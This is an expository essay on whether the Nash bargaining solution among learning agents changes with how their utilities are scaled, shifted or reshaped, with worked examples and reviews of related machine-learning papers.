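# Does Nash bargaining between learning agents depend on how their utilities are represented?

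## The Nash product and what a utility number means

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation among parties who can all do better by agreeing than by going their separate ways. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for cases such as trade between two nations or wage talks between an employer and a union. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it for systems in which one program must choose a joint plan for several agents that want different things. The rule selects an agreement using each agent's utility, a number assigned to each possible agreement. Many different sets of numbers can express the same preferences, so the selected agreement may depend on which set the rule receives.

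### Two agents and one unit

In the simplest case, two agents divide one unit of something, such as an hour of computing time. Agent 1 gets a share x and agent 2 gets the rest, 1 − x. If they don't agree, neither gets anything. Suppose for now that each agent's utility equals its share, so u₁ = x and u₂ = 1 − x.

The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some agreement can deliver. Here it is the triangle bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 1 and the two axes. Points below the line are feasible because the agents could waste part of the hour or toss a coin over whether to use it. The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is the pair of utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement, which here is (0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any single agent can bring about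 the disagreement point by refusing.

An agent's surplus is its utility from an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. The Nash product multiplies the surpluses:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The Nash solution is the feasible agreement that maximizes this product while leaving no agent worse off than disagreement. In the example, the product is x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2. In general, the product has one factor for each agent. If any agent's surplus is zero, the whole product is zero, so if some feasible agreement gives every agent a positive surplus, the Nash solution does too.

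Programs usually work with the logarithm of the product, log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂), which peaks at the same agreement and is easier to differentiate. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) use its derivative to write the Nash solution as a step-by-step procedure. Each step moves the plan along the sum of the agents' gradients (the directions in which each agent's utility rises fastest), with each gradient divided by that agent's current surplus. This division sets each agent's weight, so an error in the surplus also makes the weight wrong. An agent with a surplus of 0.1, for example, counts five times as heavily, per unit of its own utility, as an agent with a surplus of 0.5.

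### Nash's four axioms

Nash derived the product rather than assuming it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) describes two ways to derive a solution. One is to list general properties that the solution should have and deduce that only one candidate has them. The other is to model the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts alone. Nash's first paper on the subject, *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), uses the first, axiomatic method. Later writers usually list four axioms.

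Pareto optimality requires that no other feasible agreement would make one agent better off without hurting the other, which rules out leaving a tenth of the hour unused. Symmetry requires equal surpluses whenever swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged, so neither agent can be favoured for its name or its place in a list. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the agents to keep their chosen agreement when other options are removed. If a new regulation stops agent 2 from taking more than 0.8 of the hour, for example, the agents should still split the hour in half, because that split is still available.

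The remaining axiom, scale invariance, bears most directly on representation. It requires the physical agreement to stay the same when a positive affine transformation replaces either agent's utility u with au + b, where a > 0, and the disagreement point is transformed in the same way. Under this axiom, an agent cannot gain from having its utility recorded in cents instead of dollars. Nash left the axiom implicit. He numbered only three assumptions about the solution, and scale invariance enters through his remark that an individual's preferences determine a utility function only up to such a transformation. Roth (1977) states it as a separate condition in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* and notes that he is being more explicit than Nash.

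Nash proved that only maximizing the product satisfies these requirements. The proof needs scale invariance for its first step, which sets both disagreement utilities to zero and rescales both utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then lie above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, because a lottery between such a point and (1, 1) could give a product greater than 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric square with one side on that line. For the square, symmetry and Pareto optimality allow only (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the solution for the smaller feasible set, and undoing the rescaling gives the point with the largest product in the original utilities.

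Roth found that Pareto optimality need not be assumed, because it follows from scale invariance and the other conditions, provided the rule always gives both agents some positive surplus. Suppose a rule chose an agreement z although another agreement t was at least as good for both agents and better for one. We can shrink the two utility scales until t lands on z. If the agents can always throw utility away, the shrunken set of feasible agreements lies inside the original set and still contains z, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose z again. But scale invariance requires it to choose the shrunken image of z, which is a different point. No rule can do both, so every rule that meets the other conditions is Pareto optimal.

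The axiom that drew the most criticism was independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with a monotonicity requirement and showed that the resulting four axioms also single out one solution. Under this requirement, an agent should not be worse off when the feasible set grows and the other agent's best attainable utility stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives every agent the same fraction of the largest surplus it could have obtained. In the example, the most each agent could have obtained was the whole hour, a surplus of 1, so the condition is x = 1 − x and the split is again 1/2. This solution is a useful comparison because it also satisfies scale invariance, and any sensitivity it shares with the Nash solution cannot be specific to multiplying surpluses.

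Nash's model describes a negotiation only in terms of utilities. Kıbrıs notes that it treats two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point as the same problem, however different they are physically, and that critics have objected to this. When an automated system applies the rule, the rule uses no information about the hour of computing time or the agents who want it beyond their utilities, so it cannot detect a misleading number.

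### What a utility number stands for

Utility numbers in bargaining theory can carry less information than an amount of satisfaction, which is what "utility" suggests in everyday use. There are two common readings of how much less information they need to carry.

On the weaker reading, utility numbers only rank sure outcomes. If u(A) is greater than u(B), the agent prefers A to B, but the size of the gap means nothing. If an agent always wants more computing time, and x is the amount it gets, then x, 3x, x² and √x all represent its preferences equally well, because they all increase with x.

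Nash used the stronger reading, which he took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. There the numbers also represent preferences over lotteries. Nash's own illustration is a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith's preferences over such prospects meet a few consistency conditions, he has a utility function for which the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes:

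u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

This property makes the gaps meaningful and measurable. Suppose an agent's utility is 0 for no computing time and 1 for the whole hour. Its utility for half an hour is then the lowest chance of the whole hour, with nothing otherwise, that it would accept in exchange for a certain half hour. An agent that answers 50 percent has a utility of 0.5 for the half hour, which fits u = x, while one that answers 71 percent has a utility of 0.71, which fits u = √x. The two agents rank every sure share identically but differ over gambles. Because only the 0 and the 1 were free choices, a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, much as a temperature scale is fixed once someone has picked its zero and the size of a degree.

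Nash's theorem relies on the stronger reading. It assumes that the feasible set is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), because agents can agree to a lottery between two agreements and value it at the average. A system can still maximize a product of numbers that only rank outcomes, but Nash's argument no longer justifies the result.

Neither reading supplies a common unit for different agents. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack barter books, bats, pens and other small goods, and each man has his own column of arbitrary numbers for the goods' utility to him. *Theory of Games* utilities let us compare one man's gains with each other, but not with the other man's. At the Nash solution Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean Bill did better, because doubling every number in Jack's column makes his gain 10 and leaves the same goods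 changing hands. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) traces the scale axiom to the assumption that comparisons of utility between persons have no meaning, and proposes testing any bargaining rule by halving one player's unit and seeing whether the agreement changes.

### Changing the unit, moving the zero, changing the shape

The unit-division example is small enough to show what each kind of change does.

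Changing the unit means multiplying one agent's utility by a positive constant. If u₁ changes from x to 3x, the product becomes 3x(1 − x), which still peaks at x = 1/2 because its value at every possible agreement is multiplied by 3.

Moving the zero of a utility function means adding a constant to it, which leaves the outcome unchanged if the recorded disagreement utility shifts by the same amount. Say agent 1 receives a bonus of 0.2 whatever happens, so that u₁ = x + 0.2. Its disagreement utility is then also 0.2, its surplus is still x, and the split stays at 1/2. But if the program still has d₁ recorded as 0, it maximises (x + 0.2)(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.4. Agent 1 loses a tenth of the hour because its computed surplus includes a bonus it would have received anyway. Nash avoided this error by choosing utility functions that assign zero to the outcome of no cooperation before writing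 the product as u₁u₂. Systems that maximise Nash welfare, the product or geometric mean of the utilities themselves, use the same formula, but it gives the Nash solution only if each agent's utility without agreement is actually zero.

Changing the shape means applying a non-affine transformation, a strictly increasing function whose graph is not a straight line. It preserves the ranking of sure outcomes. For example, suppose u₂ = 1 − x becomes √(1 − x). Agent 2 still prefers more of the hour to less, and its utility still runs from 0 to 1. The product is now x√(1 − x). Its logarithm is log x + ½ log(1 − x), which peaks where 1/x = 1/(2(1 − x)), at x = 2/3. Agent 1's share has risen from a half to two thirds, although its own utility function has not changed.

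| Change | What the Nash solution maximises | Agent 1's share, Nash | Agent 1's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x(1 − x) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unit: u₁ tripled | 3x(1 − x) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero: 0.2 added to u₁ and to d₁ | x(1 − x) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Zero: 0.2 added to u₁ only | (x + 0.2)(1 − x) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Shape: square root of u₂ | x√(1 − x) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Shape: square root of both | √x · √(1 − x) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

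Kıbrıs works through most of these cases using a different example, in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1. With linear utilities they settle on 1/2, and doubling the Union's utility doesn't change the result. Giving the candidate a square-root utility makes it more risk-averse and lowers the tariff to 1/3 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both of which favour the Union. When both sides have square-root utilities, the tariff returns to 1/2. The division changes here because the two utilities differ in curvature, so the same distortion applied to every agent in a symmetric problem can cancel out.

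### Where a learning agent's utilities come from

Nash could assume that Bill and Jack had preferences before anyone assigned numbers to those preferences. With learning agents, the number often comes first. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its return, which is the total, discounted or average reward it collects. When such an agent bargains, its return usually serves as its utility.

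Designers often have good engineering reasons to put more into a reward than the goal. A delivery robot rewarded only on delivery will learn slowly, so its designer may also reward every metre of progress. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) studied extra rewards that come from outside the agents' task. A separate planning agent watches several learners in a social dilemma and rewards or punishes them to steer them towards cooperation. The learners respond to the combined reward, but Baumann's plots of how well they do in a coin-collecting game leave out the planning rewards. Either total, with or without the planning rewards, could reasonably be treated as a learner's utility. If the planner gave the same reward every round, the two totals would differ only in their zero. Rewards that depend on what the learner does can also change the utility's shape and may even reverse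 the ranking of outcomes, which is a bigger change than any in the table.

The other source is data. A reward model is fitted to choices, comparisons or behaviour, and it assigns numbers to outcomes that no designer has scored by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two outputs they prefer, and a model converts many such answers into scores. Gupta and colleagues identify this conversion as a way for non-affine transformations to enter unintentionally, along with hand-made rewards for intermediate progress and neural networks that approximate a person's preferences. They argue that such distortions roughly preserve each agent's preferences but still change the bargaining solution.

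Gupta and colleagues give an example in which two agents choose a point between 0 and 1. Agent 1 wants 0 and bears a cost of x²; agent 2 wants 1 and bears a cost of (x − 1)². Without agreement, each bears a cost of 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both lie at 1/2. Squaring agent 1's cost to x⁴ leaves its ranking of the points unchanged but moves both solutions. Gupta and colleagues do not say where they move, but solving the conditions puts the Nash solution at about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at about 0.62, both further from the point agent 1 wants. This is a toy example, with the squared cost chosen to prove a point about algorithms. It does not show how strongly a real reward model distorts a utility, or whether it distorts one agent's more than another's.

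Differences of unit are probably the most common of the three in practice, and the scale axiom is useful for handling them. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) treats the tasks that a single network must learn as the bargainers and uses the Nash solution to combine their competing demands on the network. The paper calls invariance to affine transformations the only one of Nash's assumptions that is not natural in this setting, but keeps it because without it a single direction can easily dominate the result.

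The remaining questions are whether training can shift the zero or the shape without anyone noticing, and how far the division would then move. Calculation and experiment can answer the second question. Whether to call the movement an error is harder to settle, because that depends on what the utility number was supposed to represent. If agent 2's utility was only a ranking, the square root is an arbitrary relabelling and agent 1's extra sixth of an hour is an accident. If the utility describes how agent 2 would choose between gambles, then √(1 − x) and 1 − x describe agents with different preferences, who arguably should get different shares.

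## The case that the Nash product does not depend on how utility is represented

If a utility function describes how an agent would choose between gambles, only its unit and its zero are arbitrary, and changing either one does not change the Nash solution. On this view, the Nash product uses all the information in a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and nothing else. Two programs that use different numbers to represent the same agents' preferences should therefore pick the same agreement.

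The proof takes two lines. Give each agent i its own constants aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ. Replace its utility uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, and its disagreement utility dᵢ with aᵢdᵢ + bᵢ. Then

(aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ) − (aᵢdᵢ + bᵢ) = aᵢ(uᵢ − dᵢ)

new Nash product = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) × old Nash product

The new product is the old product multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for every agreement, so the same agreement maximizes both products.

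The constant bᵢ cancels only if the program applies the same transformation to the disagreement utility. One way to guarantee this is to calculate the disagreement utility from the utility function itself. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) does this for markets that match agents to objects, such as pupils to schools. Each agent's disagreement utility is its average utility over all the objects, which is the utility it could expect from a random assignment. Doubling an agent's utilities then automatically doubles its disagreement utility.

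### Why only products survive

The proof so far shows only that the Nash product is one rule with this property. Its defenders' stronger argument is that hardly any other rule has it.

Economists classify measures of social welfare by the changes of utility that leave their rankings intact. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, compare two such classes. Under cardinal unit comparability, each agent may have its own zero, but all agents share one unit, as they would if every payoff were in the same currency. The sum of surpluses is then an acceptable measure, along with a family of measures that give extra weight to the worse-off. Under cardinal non-comparability, each agent has its own unit as well as its own zero, which is exactly the freedom that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities leave. Here Shilov and colleagues draw on a classical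 result from social choice theory. The only measures left are weighted products of surpluses, in which each surplus carries a positive exponent:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

The result requires three conditions besides the invariance. An outcome that is better for everyone must rank higher. Small changes in payoffs must not reverse a strict ranking. The ranking of two outcomes may depend only on the payoffs at those outcomes and at one reference point. A fourth condition, that the ranking doesn't depend on the agents' names, makes the exponents equal.

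The equal-exponent case has a short proof for two agents. If names don't matter, the surplus pairs (1, t) and (t, 1) must tie for any positive number t. Rescaling agent 1's surplus by a and agent 2's by b can't change the ranking, so (a, tb) and (ta, b) must also tie. These two pairs have the same product, and we can get any two pairs with equal products by choosing a, b and t. All pairs with equal products therefore tie, and because more for both agents is better, pairs with a higher product must rank higher.

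Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, give an argument for any number of agents and unequal weights. They take the logarithm of every surplus, so multiplying agent i's surplus by aᵢ adds log aᵢ to its logarithm. A ranking unchanged by every rescaling must therefore be unchanged by every shift of the logarithms, so it can depend only on how much each agent's logarithm differs between outcomes. A theorem of de Finetti shows that a complete and continuous ranking of this kind, in which more for everyone is better, compares weighted sums of the logarithms. Each such sum is the logarithm of a weighted product of the surpluses, so the ranking compares those products.

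The argument assumes that the rule chooses by ranking outcomes. It does not apply to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is also invariant to units but depends on the most that each agent could have obtained, and so on outcomes other than the ones being compared. Deriving the product therefore requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, or something like it, as well as invariance to units.

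Nakada and Nakamura also relax that requirement in a different way, by allowing some outcomes to be incomparable. The possible rules then range from the weighted Nash solutions to a rule that accepts any outcome unless another is better for everyone. Relaxing the requirement this way makes the rule less decisive, but each possible rule still accepts everything that some weighted Nash solution would choose.

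Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for learning systems. In their setting, one policy serves several stakeholders, each with its own reward function, and the designer needs a measure of how fair a policy is. Three of their four axioms are versions of Pareto optimality, continuity and indifference to names. The fourth says that if two pairs of policies, possibly under different rewards, have the same ratio of expected returns for each stakeholder, the measure must rank both pairs the same way. If every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies by the product of the stakeholders' expected returns. The minimum return fails the ratio axiom, and so does the generalized Gini measure, a weighted sum that favours the worse-off.

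The argument rests mainly on the ratio axiom. Multiplying one stakeholder's rewards by ten leaves every ratio unchanged, so anyone who accepts the axiom has already agreed that the choice of units is irrelevant. Shilov and colleagues defend this step directly, arguing that if each agent's unit is arbitrary, "this change gives the agent 3 more" has no fixed meaning, whereas "this change doubles the agent's surplus" does. That is a good reason for anyone who thinks the units are arbitrary, but critics who want to compare utilities between agents deny that they are.

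### A game in which the sum moves and the product does not

Shilov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Here the agents don't bargain. Each acts alone, and a designer wants to know how much welfare is lost as a result. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which divides the highest welfare that any combination of choices would give by the welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium. (A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is a different idea from the Nash solution.)

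Their figures fit a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below, measured from a baseline of zero. Both players defect in equilibrium.

| Choices | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Payoffs with player 1's tripled | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 9, 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Only player 1 defects | 4, 1 | 5 | 4 | 12, 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Only player 2 defects | 1, 4 | 5 | 4 | 3, 4 | 7 | 12 |
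| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 6, 2 | 8 | 12 |

If welfare is the sum of payoffs, the price of anarchy starts at 6/4, or 3/2. Tripling player 1's payoffs changes nothing about how either player should act, and mutual defection is still the equilibrium, but the price of anarchy rises to 13/8. The product gives 9/4 before the change and 27/12 after it, which is again 9/4. (This compares plain products. With exponents of one half, as in the general definition that Shilov and colleagues use, the ratio is 3/2 in both cases.)

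The tripling also changes which outcome has the largest sum of utilities, from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which player 1 exploits player 2. This matters because engineers use the price of anarchy as a design target, for example when they set road tolls. A toll scheme that is optimal by the sum may be optimal only in the units someone happened to use for the drivers' payoffs. Predicting what the players will do doesn't require comparing their utilities, so Shilov and colleagues conclude that any such comparison comes from the designer's choice of welfare measure.

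### How learning systems use the property

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* introduces Nash-MTL, a method that relies on invariance to units at every step of training. Several tasks share a network, and each has a gradient gᵢ, taken here as the direction in parameter space that improves the task fastest. The tasks bargain over the next step Δθ, a small change to the network's parameters whose length may not exceed a fixed limit. A task's utility is gᵢ·Δθ, its approximate improvement from the step. If the tasks don't agree, the network stays as it is and every task's utility is 0.

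The Nash solution maximizes the sum of log(gᵢ·Δθ). A longer step in a good direction helps every task, so the best step has the maximum length. At that point the gradient of the objective must be parallel to the step itself, because otherwise turning the step slightly would improve the objective. The gradient of the objective is the sum of the terms gᵢ/(gᵢ·Δθ), so, up to a constant,

Δθ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₖgₖ, where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·Δθ)

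The second equation follows because the method assumes that no task's gradient is a combination of the others, which leaves only one way to write the step. Substituting the first equation into the second gives one condition per task. If G is the matrix whose columns are the gradients, the conditions together are

GᵀGα = 1/α

where 1/α means taking the reciprocal of each entry. The program solves this approximately, through a series of easier convex problems, and then takes the step.

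Suppose two gradients are at right angles, one of length 1 and the other of length 100. Adding them gives a step that points almost entirely along the second. Under the Nash condition, each weight is αᵢ = 1/‖gᵢ‖, so both weighted gradients have length 1 and the step points midway between them. When the gradients are not at right angles, the weights also depend on the angle between them. For two gradients of length 1, both weights are 1 if the gradients are at right angles, about 1.41 if they partly conflict (a dot product of −0.5), and about 0.82 if they partly agree (a dot product of 0.5). Multiplying a task's loss by c multiplies its gradient by c and divides its weight by c, which leaves the step unchanged.

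In this setting the invariance extends further than Nash's axiom requires. If an engineer replaces one task's loss with its logarithm, a nonlinear change, then by the chain rule the new gradient is the old one divided by the current loss. Only the gradient's length changes, so Nash-MTL takes the same step as before. The same holds for any smooth transformation of a task's loss that has a positive slope, because the tasks bargain again over every small step, and over a small enough step any smooth function is close to a straight line. Agents that bargain once over a whole outcome don't have this invariance, which is why taking a square root changed the division of the computing hour.

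Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest practical claim for the property. They study a learning agent that serves several users and receives a separate reward for each. In their motivating example, a delivery company's system neglects some locations, and when engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, it begins to neglect others. Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards can lead to this kind of neglect. With equal weights, for example, returns of 10 and 0 for two users score higher than returns of 4 and 4. Fan and colleagues maximize Nash welfare instead, and they argue that the relative scales of the users' rewards then "do not need to be tuned during reward shaping".

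The claim is correct when rewards are multiplied by a positive constant, but engineers also shape rewards by adding bonuses and penalties. A bonus for every time step shifts the zero point of the return, which the formula treats as the value of no agreement. The engineers in the story could stop tuning the weights on each location, but they would still have to check whether a return of zero matched the value of no agreement.

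In negotiation games, the rules may set the zero point for the players' utilities. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), trains agents to play Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items. If the players don't reach a deal within ten turns, both get 0. The training program uses the Nash product to choose which mixture of opponents an agent should train against and, for some agents, to score the end of each game that the agent simulates while planning a move.

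Li and colleagues then had 129 people play the agents for money. The agent selected for fairness, which planned with the Nash product, averaged 5.98 points and left its human partners with 7.39, for a Nash score of 44.23. An agent trained only to increase its own return averaged 6.50 and left people with 5.86, for a score of 38.12. The fair agent was also trained differently, so the gap isn't all due to the product. The experiment also doesn't test invariance to units, because the game makes the whole pool worth 10 to each player. A sum would have been just as well defined, since the game already had a common scale and a known zero.

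### Expected products and products of expectations

Because a policy's outcome is usually uncertain, "Nash welfare" can refer to two different quantities. The first is the product of the agents' expected returns. The second is the average of the welfare calculated for each episode (one complete run of the task). Mandal and Gan use the first, as do Shilov and colleagues, who want to judge lotteries by the same expected utilities that determine how players behave. Fan and colleagues use the second.

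Fan and colleagues show how the two quantities can disagree. One policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Another always gives both of them slightly less than 0.5. The first quantity favours the first policy because each user's expected return is 0.5. But one user gets nothing in every episode, so that policy's average welfare is 0, and the second quantity favours the steady policy. Fan and colleagues prefer that answer because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair every time it runs. However, both users have a lower expected return under the steady policy. The second quantity is also harder to maximize: Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can in general get arbitrarily close to the best policy.

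Multiplying one agent's returns by a constant doesn't change which policy is chosen, whether the Nash product is computed from expected returns or averaged over episodes, because the constant factors out of the average. Replacing the product with the geometric mean also leaves the choice unchanged with expected returns, but it can change the choice when the root is taken in each episode before averaging. Suppose one policy always gives two agents 1 each, and another gives them 2 each with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The average product is 1 for the first policy and 1.2 for the second, while the average geometric mean is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Maximising the average product therefore selects the second policy, even though it lowers each agent's expected return from 1 to 0.6.

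This matters in practice because published systems mix the versions. Li and colleagues' fair agent averages plain products over simulated games when it plans, but the Nash scores in their human study are within half a percent of the product of the two average payoffs. Readers therefore can't tell which policy a system will choose just from the statement that it "maximizes Nash welfare", even when everyone agrees on the utilities.

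### What "scale invariance" has to mean

Some papers understate the Nash product's scale invariance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, assign agents to options with unknown rewards, such as drivers to districts of a city. They use Nash welfare partly because it is scale-invariant, which they define as the best assignment staying the same when all utilities are multiplied by the same constant. The sum and the minimum of utilities also have that property. For example, converting every driver's earnings from dollars to cents can't change which assignment has the largest total. Converting only one driver's earnings can change which assignment has the largest sum, but not which has the largest product. Xu and colleagues' objective has this stronger property too, so this mistake weakens their argument but doesn't affect their method.

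Other papers state scale invariance correctly. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) defines it as invariance to multiplying one agent's utility function by some factor. Because Nash welfare has this property, its worst-case loss under a voting rule is the same whether or not the analyst first normalizes the voters' utilities. *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016) makes the same point about dividing indivisible items, and adds that rescaling one agent's values does not change how closely an algorithm approximates the optimum.

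However, that statement concerns the quality of an approximation, and the allocation an approximate algorithm returns can still depend on units. Aldridge found this in an earlier version of the matching algorithm, which sorted agents by a score calculated from their raw reports. In a two-agent market, doubling every number in one agent's report changed the allocation from one with a positive Nash product to one with a product of zero. The corrected algorithm first scales every report to length 1.

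*FairFRESH* (Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini, 2026) describes a system with a milder version of the problem, which divides the food in a household's pantry using learned utilities. Everyone starts with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the program maximizes the sum of log(1 + Uᵢ/ε) for a small constant ε. This is equivalent to maximizing the Nash product with every disagreement utility set to −ε instead of 0. If one member's utilities are multiplied by ten, ε would also have to grow tenfold for that member to keep the result the same, but it stays fixed. The effect is largest at the start, when the program compares Uᵢ/ε across the household and gives the first item to the member with the largest value. Once a member has some food, the scale of their utilities nearly cancels out. In tests on four-person households, rescaling one member's utilities changed at most 1.5% of the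 assignments.

### The two conditions

Even with an exact algorithm, the view depends on a correct zero and a correct shape.

Much of the work on learning systems takes the zero point of utility as given. Mandal and Gan assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026) judge a learner by the geometric mean of its expected rewards over successive rounds. They assume that these rewards are never negative because the measure would otherwise be undefined. These assumptions make the formula computable, but they don't ensure that zero is the value of having no agreement. In a clinical trial, which Sarkar and colleagues give as an application, a patient's number of days in good health is never negative, but an untreated patient may still have many healthy days.

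The shape of a utility function matters because the proof covers only changes of the form aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ. Taking the square root of an agent's surplus halves its exponent in the product, which has the same effect as halving the agent's weight. In the computing-hour example, taking the square root of agent 2's surplus changed the split exactly as much as giving agent 1 twice agent 2's weight would have. Nobody could tell from the split alone whether agent 2 was risk-averse, had less bargaining power, or had a utility function that was distorted by mistake.

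## The case that the shape of a utility function should affect the division

An agent's choices between gambles can reveal whether it is risk-averse, although a split can't. Agent 2's square-root utility means that it would trade a guaranteed half hour of computing time only for at least about a 71 percent chance of the whole hour. On the view examined here, the square root is therefore a fact about agent 2, and a bargaining rule should respond to it. Zhang and Zhang (2014), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, argue that the curve of a utility function expresses a player's attitude to risk, and that a transformation preserving only the order of outcomes discards this useful information.

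### A definition without utility numbers

The view can be stated without utility numbers, as Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson did in 1992. According to Grant and Kajii's *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, the three described a bargaining problem by its feasible alternatives, a disagreement outcome, and each player's preferences over lotteries on these.

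The lottery p·y gives agreement y with probability p and disagreement otherwise. If agreement z has been proposed and one agent demands y instead, its demand is credible at p if it prefers p·y to z, meaning that it would risk a breakdown with probability 1 − p to get y. The other agent can resist if, at the same p, it likes p·z at least as much as y. Agreement z is the solution if each agent can resist every credible demand the other could make.

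An equal split of the hour fails this test when agent 1 is risk-neutral and agent 2 has square-root utility. Suppose agent 1 demands 0.6 of the hour. It prefers an 84 percent chance of 0.6 to a certain 0.5. Agent 2 would rather concede and keep 0.4 than hold out for an 84 percent chance of 0.5. Conceding gives it a utility of √0.4 ≈ 0.63, while holding out gives it an expected utility of 0.59.

For agents that maximize expected utility, this definition gives the Nash product. Set both disagreement utilities to zero. Agent i's demand is credible when p is greater than uᵢ(z)/uᵢ(y), and agent j can resist when p is at least uⱼ(y)/uⱼ(z). Agent j can therefore resist every credible demand exactly when

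uⱼ(y)/uⱼ(z) ≤ uᵢ(z)/uᵢ(y), or equivalently uᵢ(y)uⱼ(y) ≤ uᵢ(z)uⱼ(z)

So z must have the largest product. On this account, multiplying utilities is just a quick way to find an agreement that the agents' choices already determine. *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* calls this the "ordinal Nash" solution. The name is slightly misleading because the definition uses preferences over lotteries, not only the ranking of sure outcomes.

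### Negotiation with a risk of breakdown

The threats in that definition are hypothetical. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connect the Nash solution to an actual sequence of offers. In their model, two agents take turns proposing a division, and in one version each rejection carries a small risk that the talks end for good.

Let that risk be q, and let breakdown be worth zero to both agents. Agent 1 proposes a share x for itself, and agent 2 proposes a share y for agent 1. In equilibrium, each proposal leaves the other agent indifferent between accepting and waiting to make its own:

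u₁(y) = (1 − q)u₁(x)

u₂(1 − x) = (1 − q)u₂(1 − y)

Combining the equations gives u₁(x)u₂(1 − x) = u₁(y)u₂(1 − y), so the two proposals have the same Nash product. The product has a single peak, which must lie between them, and both proposals approach it as the breakdown risk q shrinks. Suppose agent 1 is risk-neutral and agent 2 has square-root utility. With a 10 percent risk of breakdown, agent 1 gets a share of 0.70 if it proposes first and 0.63 if agent 2 does. With a 1 percent risk, the shares are 0.670 and 0.663, and the limit is 2/3.

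### Fear of ruin

The same balance shows up in the calculus. In unit division, setting the derivative of the log product to zero gives a condition that Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, also use. With each marginal utility uᵢ′ taken with respect to the agent's own share, it is

(u₁ − d₁)/u₁′ = (u₂ − d₂)/u₂′

Aumann and Kurz called this ratio of surplus to marginal utility an agent's "fear of ruin". Suppose an agent could get a little more, h, by running a small risk q of losing the whole agreement. It is indifferent to taking the risk when q is about h × u′/(u − d), so an agent with a greater fear of ruin accepts less risk for the same gain.

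At an equal split, agent 1, who is risk-neutral, would accept about a 2 percent chance of ruin for an extra hundredth of an hour. Agent 2, who has square-root utility, would accept only about 1 percent, so agent 1 can push harder. When agent 1 has two thirds, both would accept about 1.5 percent, and neither has an advantage. Rasmusen gives a similar intuition for a different model of breakdown, in which whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks fail and so has less incentive to be tough.

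For power utilities, the condition gives a simple formula. Let uᵢ = xᵢ^aᵢ, with disagreement worth zero. Then uᵢ′ = aᵢxᵢ^(aᵢ − 1), and agent i's fear of ruin is xᵢ/aᵢ. If this is equal for everyone, each share is proportional to its exponent, and because the shares add up to 1,

xᵢ = aᵢ/(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

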